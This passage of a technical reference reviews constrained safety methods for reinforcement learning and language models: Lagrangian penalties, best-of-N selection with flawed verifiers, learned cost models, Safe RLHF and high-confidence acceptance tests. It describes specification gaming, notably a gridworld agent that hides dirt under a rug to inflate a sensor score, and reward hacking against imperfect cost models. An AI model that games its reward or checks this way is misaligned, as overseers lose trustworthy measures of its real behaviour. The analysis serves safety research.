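Systems that subtract a penalty from the reward have a related weakness. The derivation in this subsection is this reference's own and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose an answer has a true cost of $c$, but the cost model underestimates it by $\delta$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the answer's score is

$$r - \lambda(c - \delta) = (r - \lambda c) + \lambda\delta.$$

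The mistake adds $\lambda\delta$ to the score the answer deserves. A stricter price therefore punishes recognized harm more, but it also pays more for every error of the cost model. In an invented example, the cost model scores a safe answer correctly and misses the harm in an unsafe one entirely:

| Answer | Reward | True cost | Estimated cost | Score at $\lambda = 1$ | Score at $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
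| Safe | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At the lower penalty weight, the system returns the safe answer. Tripling the weight makes it switch to the unsafe answer, which would have scored −8 if its harm had been estimated correctly. A developer who raised the weight after seeing harmful outputs would make this case worse.

This reversal happens only if the unsafe answer's estimated cost is lower than the safe answer's. When the cost model detects most of the harm, a higher penalty weight still works as intended. But in best-of-N, drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one harmful answer has a very low estimated cost. When the penalty weight is very high, the ranking depends almost entirely on estimated cost, so the selected answer is either unusually safe or a harmful one whose cost was badly underestimated.

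A filter limits this damage. With a safety limit of 1, both answers in the table pass, neither gets a bonus for a low estimated cost, and the system returns the safe answer because its reward is higher. A penalty that applies only to cost above the limit has the same advantage. Neither method helps if the misjudged answer also has the higher reward, which is the case Wachi and colleagues analyze. The robot study *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026, title shortened) likewise separates violations that its safety model fails to predict from those that the model predicts but the system accepts for a better task score.

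### The limits of the theory

The bounds for constrained best-of-N assume that the N answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the filter checks each answer once, and that the selection rules do not change. They also cover sequences of actions by a robot or an agent, provided that the system draws each complete sequence independently before choosing among them. They do not cover methods that use scores for unfinished answers to decide what to generate next, such as beam search, tree search and InferenceGuard's search over blocks of text.

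The coverage bound is more general because it applies to any rule that returns only passing answers. But using it requires knowing the coverage coefficient. That coefficient has a known limit for constrained pessimistic sampling, but for an adaptive search it is usually unknown and may be very large.

The reward tails are also hard to measure. Estimating $\Psi_A$ and $\Psi_B$ requires knowing which passing answers are truly unsafe, and a few hundred answers provide almost no information about one-in-10,000 events. A developer can check whether unsafe answers have an advantage among the top scores at the N in use, but this does not show what would happen with many more draws.

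Wachi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that adaptive methods amplify a filter's errors more than independent draws do, because such methods repeatedly steer generation towards high scores. For instance, an agent that rewrites a rejected answer until it passes can succeed by finding unsafe wording that the filter wrongly accepts, as well as by making the answer safe.

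## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

A simulator can record the true cost of everything an agent does. For example, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses a small maze in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every step. Each step inside a marked cell adds 1 to the cost, and the limit on expected cost is 5. The program counts those steps exactly, so anybody can check whether a trained agent meets the limit. Researchers can also give the agent a learned cost model instead of the true count, then measure the difference between learned and true cost. With language models, they can only estimate this difference, using another judge that can itself be wrong.

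### Limits on a known cost

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym, long the standard test bed, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and it reports reward and cost separately. The researchers compared constrained policy optimization, which Achiam had helped design two years earlier, with standard algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. The Lagrangian methods kept costs near the limit more reliably. Constrained policy optimization often exceeded it, which the researchers attributed to approximations in the practical algorithm.

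Lagrangian training still does well on Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the true cost of six tasks, as a comparison for its own method. Averaged over five training runs, the final cost was below the limit on three tasks and above it by at most 3.5% on the other three. The runs differed by more than that, so the method essentially met the limit. The limit is loose, though. In the Goal task, it allows an average of 20 collisions per 1,000-step episode.

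Methods that learn from stored past experience are less dependable. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that several Lagrangian methods earned high rewards on two button-pressing tasks and a running task but clearly exceeded the limit. A method that kept the agent inside an estimated safe region had low costs and low rewards. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to inaccurate cost predictions. The simulator gives the true cost of each step, but a neural network has to predict the cost of the rest of the episode. While those predictions are poor, the Lagrange multiplier moves in the wrong direction or swings back and forth.

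Their own method adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian. If $Q(a)$ is the predicted future reward of an action, $Q_c(a)$ its predicted future cost and $d$ the limit, the agent prefers actions with a low value of

$$-Q(a) + \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(Q_c(a) - d)\right)^2 - \lambda^2}{2\rho}.$$

The penalty for one more unit of cost is now $\max(0, \lambda + \rho(Q_c(a) - d))$, so it depends on how far the action's predicted cost $Q_c(a)$ is above or below the limit $d$, even before $\lambda$ changes. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the penalty per additional unit is 3 for an action 4 units above the limit and zero for an action at least 2 units below it. Cheng and colleagues also average the predictions of several cost networks. They report that this method met the limit on every task they tested.

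They also claim that the quadratic term leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the optimal multiplier, which is not true in general. In the earlier two-answer example with a limit of 0.25, adding the term with $\rho = 1$ lowers the probability of the risky answer from 25% to about 21%. Training can correct this by readjusting $\lambda$, so the error matters more for the theorem than for the experiments.

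### Costs learned from comparisons

Li and colleagues then hid the true cost and trained agents on learned costs. Their data were pairs of episodes, labeled with which episode was safer and whether each was within the limit. A program computed the labels from the true cost, so they contain no human annotation errors. Each method was allowed 20,000 queries.

One cost model follows *Safe RLHF*, using a Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons and safety labels to fix the zero point. The table compares the true cost of the final agents with that of the agent trained on true costs. The last column shows the results for the method Li and colleagues propose.

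| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model | Cost model with dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

With the ordinary cost model, agents exceeded the limit on true cost on five of the six tasks, by 35% on Goal. The researchers also report the learned cost for Goal, Push and Button. On those tasks it ended close to its own limit of zero, so the training algorithm had worked as intended, but the costs it was given were wrong.

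The cost model judged episodes quite well, with 82% to 85% accuracy on those three tasks. On Button it was slightly more accurate than the model with a dead zone (82% against 80%), yet its agent exceeded the limit by 27% while the other agent stayed below it. Accuracy is a poor guide here because meeting a limit on average cost depends on how large the costs are. Suppose the limit is 20, nine episodes have a cost of 10 each, and a tenth has a cost of 130, so the true average is 22. A model that predicts 10 for each of the first nine and 30 for the last ranks and classifies all ten correctly, but its predicted average is 12, which is below the limit.

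Li and colleagues argue that such rare, very costly episodes are typical of robots, since one collision often leads to more. To address this, they change the loss for unsafe episodes from $-\log \sigma(\hat C)$ to $-\log \sigma(\hat C - \delta)$, where $\hat C$ is the episode's learned cost and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The change pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes beyond a "dead zone" of width $\delta$ above the threshold.

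They prove that, from the same starting point and with the same step size, gradient descent on the new loss gives every unsafe episode a higher learned cost. The proof treats each episode's cost as a separate number, although a real network shares its weights among all episodes. It also does not show that the higher costs match the true ones; whether they do depends on $\delta$. In their tests, a $\delta$ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent overcautious. They could make this comparison only because they had the true costs.

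A simpler fix would be to keep the ordinary model and train with a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10. They found that the true cost fell, but the balance of reward and safety was worse than with the dead zone.

Labels collected during the agent's training also mattered. The full method uses 2,000 of its queries on episodes from the agent in training, and uses the resulting labels to update the cost model and adjust $\delta$. With only the cost model from before training, the true cost ended at 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limit. An agent in training moves towards behaviour that is rare in the original data, so the cost model has been trained on fewer examples of it.

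Learned costs can also be too high. Another method in the comparison, which learns a yes-or-no cost for each step, produced a Button agent with a true cost of only 4.26 against a limit of 40. The agent earned a negative reward, so it was safe mainly because it did little of the task.

### Costs inferred from bad examples

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, used even less information. Their agent learns only from recordings, without rewards or costs. Most recordings show high-reward episodes with all levels of cost. Another 50 show high-reward episodes with costs in the top 30% and serve as examples of what to avoid.

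The cost model gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. Training compares five-step segments with a Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the segment from a bad example as costlier. That label is sometimes wrong, because the general recordings contain costly episodes too, but it is right on average. A second loss term gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. The agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with a penalty for predicted future cost. The penalty's weight rises when the agent's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones. Burnwal and colleagues start from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), but their final training objective omits the cost limit, so the method penalizes cost without enforcing a chosen maximum.

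Predicted cost tracked true cost well on three tasks. In two of them, a simulated walker or four-legged "ant" must keep to a speed limit, and in the third, a robot circles close to a boundary. Predicted cost tracked true cost only partly for a speed-limited swimmer and for two tasks with goals or buttons among obstacles. The quality of the examples may partly explain this. The average cost of the walker's bad examples was about five times that of its general recordings, and the ant's ratio was nearly four. The swimmer's ratio was only 1.4, which gives a cost model little to learn from.

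How well a cost model tracked the recordings did not always predict how well the agent performed. Replacing the learned cost with the true one hardly changed results on the three speed tasks, including the swimmer. It improved the circling agent, even though that agent's cost model had tracked the recordings well. On the goal and button tasks, the agents with learned costs kept their costs low but earned less reward.

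Burnwal and colleagues report that the method was safer overall than the other imitation methods, with an average advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best of them across the six tasks. This result depends on the number and kind of bad examples. On the circling task, safety worsened as the researchers reduced the number of bad examples from 50 to 5. When the bad examples had low rewards as well as high costs, no method learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested. The researchers warn that an agent may not learn to avoid a kind of harm missing from the examples.

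### A deliberate gap between sensor and goal

The error arose unintentionally in the experiments with learned costs, but Osei (2026) deliberately built one into the experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or hide a patch under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so hiding dirt raises the reading as much as removing it. The true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

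Two hand-written policies confirmed the gap between sensor score and deliveries on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid all the dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries, while the one that cleaned honestly averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor score in one fixed layout, and it ended with a score of 23 and no deliveries.

The remedy subtracts 2.0 times a cost from the training reward. The cost is 1 each time the agent covers dirt, and 1 more if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The multiplier stays fixed throughout training. Covering a patch raises the sensor score by 1 and costs 2, so it no longer pays. Because the agent can carry only one patch at a time, every patch that disappears from the sensor's view was delivered, covered or still in the robot at the end. This gives an exact identity for each episode:

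$$\text{rise in sensor score} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}.$$

If software kept the agent's cost from ever exceeding $K$, the number of deliveries in every episode would be at least the rise in the score minus $K$. Osei derives this bound but does not test it, since the trained agent faces only a penalty, not a cap.

With the penalty, the final agent covered nothing, delivered two of the four patches and again had a sensor score of 23. Osei writes that it also abandoned no dirt, but the recorded cost of 1 contradicts this, because an agent that covers nothing can only incur that cost by carrying undelivered dirt at the end. Discounting may explain why the agent picked up dirt it did not deliver (this calculation is not in the paper). With the discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 39 steps ahead is worth only 0.27 now, less than the 1 the agent earns by picking up the dirt.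 The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, since its score must have risen by 3, from 20 to 23, but the check of the identity lists a rise of 2.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalized agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalized agent. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the agent apparently needed the demonstrations to learn to clean it up instead.

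The identity is exact because Osei could list every way to fool the sensor. In a richer setting, the cost would miss any trick the designer had not thought of.

### Choosing among a robot's candidate movements

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot study by Vanshaj Khattar and colleagues, is the experiment closest to selection among text answers. It uses a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, and leaves that model unchanged. At each decision, the model proposes N short movements, a verifier scores them, and the arm carries out five steps of the best-scoring movement. An episode has at most 200 steps, or 40 decisions.

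The verifier runs each proposal in a physics simulator for five steps. The safety score starts at 0 and drops by 0.2 for each predicted violation, to a minimum of −1. The task score ranges from −1 to 1 and measures progress, such as moving the gripper towards an object. The main experiments add the two scores with equal weight, so enough progress can outweigh a predicted violation.

The 60 cases consist of 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty. They involve grasping objects correctly and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The researchers ran each case ten times for every setting, with N between 1 and 75. Because the robot is simulated, they could give the verifier either an exact copy of the robot's world or a copy with a controlled error. The first error adds random noise to the predicted object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 cm along each axis. In the others,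 the arm in the verifier's copy responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The arm that carries out the movement always behaves normally.

| | Episodes completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
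| Best of 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Together, the three flawed verifiers reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1%, about a fifth of the reduction achieved with a perfect verifier, and this difference could be due to chance. Overall, selection with a flawed verifier did not make the robot less safe than no selection, but it mostly wasted the extra proposals. The researchers could not see this from the predicted scores. With noisy positions and 75 proposals, the chosen movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 and an average true score of 0.020.

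#### Violations that the verifier misses

Khattar and colleagues used the two easier levels, 40 cases in total, to test whether a strict filter would do better than a penalty. Their "safety-first" rule is constrained best-of-N, with the task score as the reward and a filter that rejects any predicted violation. They applied it to stored decisions from the runs with noisy positions, first to five of the proposals and then to more. The rule can choose an unsafe movement only if the verifier wrongly predicted it to be safe.

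The number of decisions with such a movement rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75 proposals. All 60 cases together produced about 20,000 stored decisions with this error, so the rate at 75 proposals was probably still only around 1%.

Part of the rise could come from how the rule handles total rejection. With five proposals, the rule rejected all of them as unsafe at 268 decisions and chose no movement, and the error count leaves those decisions out. With 75 proposals, it always found one it accepted. In principle, all 66 additional errors could have occurred at those 268 decisions. That would still be a problem, because sampling until something passes would have turned some refusals to act into unsafe movements, but it would not mean that the rule chose worse at the other decisions.

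The tests with the two errors in the arm's dynamics give clearer evidence because the researchers counted movements the robot had carried out. As N grew, missed unsafe movements rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. These runs used the weighted score, but a strict filter would have selected the same movements. A movement with no predicted violation has a safety score of zero, so if it has the highest weighted score, it also has the highest task score among the movements that pass the filter.

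#### Cases that got worse

In some cases, more proposals did reduce safety. Khattar and colleagues picked the following examples after seeing the results, so they show that this can happen, but not how often. Each single task has only ten episodes per setting, and each group has 50.

| Selected case | Verifier error | Change in N | Completed safely | With a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks near humans (group) | Arm too strong | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
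| Easiest obstacle tasks (group) | Arm too strong | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% |
| Handing over a soda can | Noisy positions | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% throughout |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 to 50 | 60% to 20% | 40% to 80% |
| Placing a frying pan | Noisy positions | 5 to 75 | 10% to 0% | 0% throughout |

The first result held up when the researchers increased the repetitions to 18 per case, with violations rising from 13% to 20%. The pattern for the obstacle tasks weakened, and even in the original runs performance partly recovered at 75 proposals. Predicted scores in both groups fell between 30 and 75 proposals, so neither fits the usual picture of reward hacking, in which the predicted score rises while true quality falls.

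The frying pan task fits it better, since its predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while its true score fell from just above zero to just below. With a perfect verifier, the robot completed this task safely every time. In the easiest obstacle tasks with noisy positions, the scores diverged in the same way, and violations rose from 14% to 18%, a difference of two episodes, as the number of proposals increased from 30 to 75.

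#### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-N with all 75 proposals and varied its sharpness, meaning how strongly it favours high scores. At the best settings, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% with the weak arm, from 9.5% to 7.2% with the strong arm and from 9.8% to 8.2% with noisy positions. Safe completion rose by 4.3, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. The best sharpness differed for each error, so a developer who does not know the verifier's error would have to guess the setting.

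Soft selection with either faulty arm completed slightly more episodes safely (53.0% and 52.2%) than strict selection with the perfect verifier (49.8%). The difference may be due to chance, but the verifier is perfect only in its physics. Its score covers only the next five steps, so the best-scoring movement may not be the best one for the whole task.

They also recalibrated the weights of the safety and task scores to maximize the average true score on stored decisions. The next table compares soft selection before and after this change.

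| Verifier error | New safety weight | New task weight | Completed safely | With a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 0 | 8.43 | 45.5% to 47.7% | 8.5% to 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 6.80 | 5.35 | 54.2% to 48.8% | 3.2% to 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 5.79 | 12.08 | 52.3% to 53.9% | 5.4% to 4.4% |

Recalibration helped with the strong arm, especially on the hard tasks near humans, where it reduced the number of episodes with a violation from 6 to 2 out of 50. With the weak arm, it made both measures worse. With noisy positions, it switched off the safety score, even though the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same cases. If noise makes predicted violations almost useless, ignoring them can raise the average combined score. A separate safety limit would have prevented the developer from making that trade unnoticed. The new weights also changed how strongly the rule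 favours high scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the balance between safety and progress.

### What carries over to language models

The problem with averages applies directly to text, because cost models for language models use the same Bradley–Terry loss that failed on five of six robot tasks. A developer who checks only how often a cost model ranks two answers correctly does not know whether its average is right. The size of the resulting error may differ for text, because robot costs have extreme values when collisions follow one another within an episode, and harm in a single answer may not accumulate in this way.

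The need for fresh labels should also apply to language models. Training changes which answers a model gives, just as it changes where a robot goes, and a cost model fitted to old answers can miss new kinds of harm. Fresh labels for text will be less reliable than the labels Li and colleagues used, which came from a program that never mislabeled an episode.

The effect in the robot experiment can also occur with text, because it requires only selection among several candidates using a score that is sometimes wrong. The size of the effect cannot be carried over to text, because Khattar and colleagues chose the errors themselves, and a different amount of noise would have given different numbers. A learned text classifier also makes different kinds of errors. For example, it may miss a harmful request whenever the request appears in an unusual style. Such a blind spot can affect every candidate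 for a prompt at once, whereas random noise affects each candidate separately.

A robot also chooses many times in one episode. If 1% of choices were unsafe and the errors were independent, about a third of episodes with 40 choices would contain at least one unsafe choice. A system that picks once among finished answers can err only once per prompt. Methods that select block by block, and agents that take many actions in a row, are more like the robot because they have multiple chances to err.

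When no output passes the filter, a chatbot can refuse, which is usually harmless, but stopping a robot arm halfway through a movement may be dangerous, for example if it is holding a pan over somebody's hand. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping was safe.

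## Experiments that train language models under a safety constraint

Dai and colleagues describe *Safe RLHF* as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with training on human preferences. They started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts, so an improvement would be easy to see.

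### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Crowdworkers checked every answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to decide which mattered more. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a thorough answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

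Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed about safety in about a third of cases, and the cost model is trained on these labels.

For a pair in which the annotators judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model's loss is

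$$-\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1\, c(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2\, c(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labeled harmful and $-1$ for one labeled harmless. The first term rewards the right order, and the other two reward the right sign. Suppose both answers are safe and have costs of −1 and −3. Raising both costs by 2 leaves the first term unchanged, but the two label terms grow from 0.36 to 1.63, because one safe answer now has a positive cost.

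Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. In each round they drew three to six answers per prompt from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that still produced harmful answers. Each cost model therefore learned from fresh answers. Fresh data also helped the simulated robots of Li and colleagues stay within their limits.

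The first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe. After the attack prompts were added to the data, accuracy was 84.5% in the second round and 85.9% in the third. All three cost models ranked only about three quarters of the pairs of answers correctly.

The language model became less harmful and more helpful. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the answers from the model after round three. In direct comparisons, the final model gained 238 points for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess when people judged, and 268 when GPT-4 judged. A 238-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. Helpfulness rose by 364 points when people judged and 245 when GPT-4 judged.

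GPT-4 had no part in the training, so it was an independent judge. The crowdworkers judged new answers but were only partly independent, because the project's crowdworkers had also supplied the labels for the cost model. A kind of harm that they tended to overlook would be missing from both the labels and the evaluation. The least independent check was the researchers' scoring of answers with a "unified" cost model trained on data from all three rounds.

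The researchers built the test set themselves and included a tenth of the attack prompts from each round. Those attacks had targeted earlier versions of the model, so the 2.45% does not measure how the final model would do against someone searching for weaknesses specific to that version.

Dai and colleagues also compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still preferred the model trained with the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier would give the same model, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. In practice, the adjustable multiplier saves the developer from running that search.

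A constraint can also protect against errors in the reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to the quality of answers rather than their safety. They combined several reward models and looked for the score on each beyond which higher reward went with worse quality. Gao and colleagues had already measured this turning point for single reward models. Moskovitz and colleagues then used Lagrange multipliers to keep training from pushing any reward past its turning point. Finding these points requires a separate, more trustworthy measure of quality.

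### A limit on every answer

To prevent safety compensation, in which very safe answers make up for harmful ones, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* replaces the cost $c$ in the training objective with $\max(c, 0)$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max(c(x,y),\, 0)].$$

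In each training step, Peng and colleagues split the sampled answers by cost. For answers with a cost of at most 0, the update optimizes only the reward. For the others, it also penalizes the cost, with weight $\lambda$. After each step, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the average excess cost, up to a fixed maximum, and it never falls. In the earlier example with costs of −10 and 5, *Safe RLHF* would lower its multiplier, while this method would raise $\lambda$.

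The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. They compared it with *Safe RLHF* and with SACPO, which applies DPO first for one goal and then for the other. The first two columns of results come from the same cost model that supplied the new method's training signal, and the last column comes from GPT-4.

| Starting model | Further training | Average learned cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
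|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | *Safe RLHF* | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | *Safe RLHF* | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

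In the Llama model trained with *Safe RLHF*, safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average cost. The average was far below zero, yet the cost model rated almost a quarter of the answers unsafe. Rectified training cut that share to less than a tenth. The share of answers rated safe by GPT-4, the independent judge, also rose by more than 20 percentage points for both starting models. Helpfulness did not fall, according to the reward model.

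GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did. Some of this gap comes from the prompts, because GPT-4 judged answers to a different set, on which even the untrained models did worse. But different prompts alone do not readily explain why the order of the methods changed. With Alpaca-7B, *Safe RLHF* beat SACPO by 10 points according to the cost model and lost to it by 8 points according to GPT-4. The order likely changed because *Safe RLHF* trains directly against a cost model and SACPO does not, so a cost model of the same family overrates *Safe RLHF*.

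Peng and colleagues present the comparison with *Safe RLHF* as a test of the $\max(c, 0)$ term alone, but their method also differs in its penalty weight, which can only rise. A simpler change, keeping the limit on the average but making it stricter, might have achieved some of the same gain.

### Testing the finished model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues use a stricter average limit in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, and add an acceptance test at the end. They divide the prompts into two sets. The first set is for training. When training is over, the model answers the second set of $m$ prompts, and the cost model scores these answers. If $\bar c$ is their average cost and $s$ their standard deviation, the test calculates the upper bound

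$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\, m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\, m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the tolerated failure probability. If $U$ is at or below the safety limit, the developer gets the new model. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the old model.

For example, with 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5, a limit of 0 and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin for uncertainty is about 0.10. A model with a measured average cost of −0.20 passes, but one with an average of −0.05 fails even though it is below the limit.

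Under the theorem, the procedure returns a model over the limit with a probability of at most $\delta$, but this does not mean that 90% of the *returned* models are within the limit. If training always produced a model slightly over the limit, the test would still accept nearly one in ten, and all of those would be violations. The guarantee also covers only one attempt. A developer who retrained such a model 20 times, with new test prompts each time, would have up to an 88% chance of at least one pass.

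Another condition is that the prompts in use have the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues point out that this can fail when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The t-test also assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts.

#### What the guarantee is about

The guarantee applies to the average score from the trained cost model, not directly to human judgments of safety. The scores are less closely tied to those judgments than in *Safe RLHF*, because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues deliberately leave out the safety labels and train the cost model only on comparisons. Comparisons alone do not determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so an average cost below zero need not mean that people would find the answers safe, even if the cost model ranks every pair correctly.

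In the main test of the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with 1,000 prompts per run and $\delta = 0.1$. They scored the results on a large held-out set using the same cost model and found no violations. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4% of the time. But every trained model also passed the acceptance test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject a bad one.

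Another experiment tested five limits from 0 down to −12 on Llama 3.2-3B. The models from *Safe RLHF* violated the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, while the new method's models met all five. Each limit had one run, and the cost model used in training again scored the results.

GPT-4 independently compared the two models' answers to 100 unseen prompts. It rated the new method's answers more harmless in 46 cases and those of *Safe RLHF* more harmless in 29, with 25 ties. A difference that large would occur about one time in 15 if the two models were equally harmless. The new method had a clearer lead in helpfulness, at 55 to 30 with 15 ties.

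The acceptance test cannot have caused these improvements, because it leaves the model's weights as they are. They must come from the training, which uses the constraint

$$\bar c + K s \le d$$

in place of $\bar c \le d$. The factor $K$ depends on the number of answers in a training batch and in the final test. With the settings from the paper, a batch of 64 answers and 4,000 test prompts, it would be about 0.7. A model with a standard deviation of 5 would then need an average cost of −3.4 to satisfy a limit of 0.

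This margin is meant to make passing the test more likely, but it also discourages a wide spread of costs. If costs were normally distributed, a limit on the average alone would allow half of all answers to have costs above zero, while this constraint would allow about a quarter. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu and colleagues, March 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can restrict the worst answers directly even when most answers are very safe.

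### Harmless answers with alarming words

None of these changes to the limit helps if the cost model scores answers wrongly. Pandit and colleagues argue that the cost model from *Safe RLHF* often does, because its scores depend more on wording than on meaning. Any score above zero counts as unsafe. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer says that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. That answer scored 0.80. A refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" scored 0.70.

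They also blame the loss function. With $k$ answers to a prompt, there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their calculation with five answers, a safe answer that is slightly more harmful than another safe answer gets a cost of 0.1, which marks it as unsafe.

That calculation does not match the published loss, which includes both safety labels in every comparison, so the weight of the labels grows with the number of pairs. If the safer answer has a cost of −0.9, as in their example, the published loss is lowest when the other answer has a cost of −0.45, however often the pair is repeated. A real network can still misjudge safe answers because it cannot fit every score separately, but the counting argument does not explain these errors.

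#### A replacement cost model

Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier, starting from Llama-2-7B-chat, on 2,500 prompt–answer pairs that people had labeled safe or unsafe. Many of the safe examples contained alarming words. Under the labeling rule, any information that could assist harm made an answer unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose.

To compare the two cost models on equal data, they also trained this classifier on the *Safe RLHF* training set and tested both on 1,000 labeled answers from the matching test set.

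| Cost model | Safe answers recognized | Unsafe answers recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| Replacement | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Dai and colleagues reported at least 84.5% for all their cost models. When Peng and colleagues ran a public version of the cost model from *Safe RLHF* on test prompts from the same dataset, it accepted 44% of Alpaca-7B's answers. The cost model accepted only 4.4% of the answers in the table. The answers were different, but a tenfold gap suggests that the version, the input format or the threshold differed too. The examples show that the cost model makes this kind of error, but how often it does so under its intended settings is uncertain.

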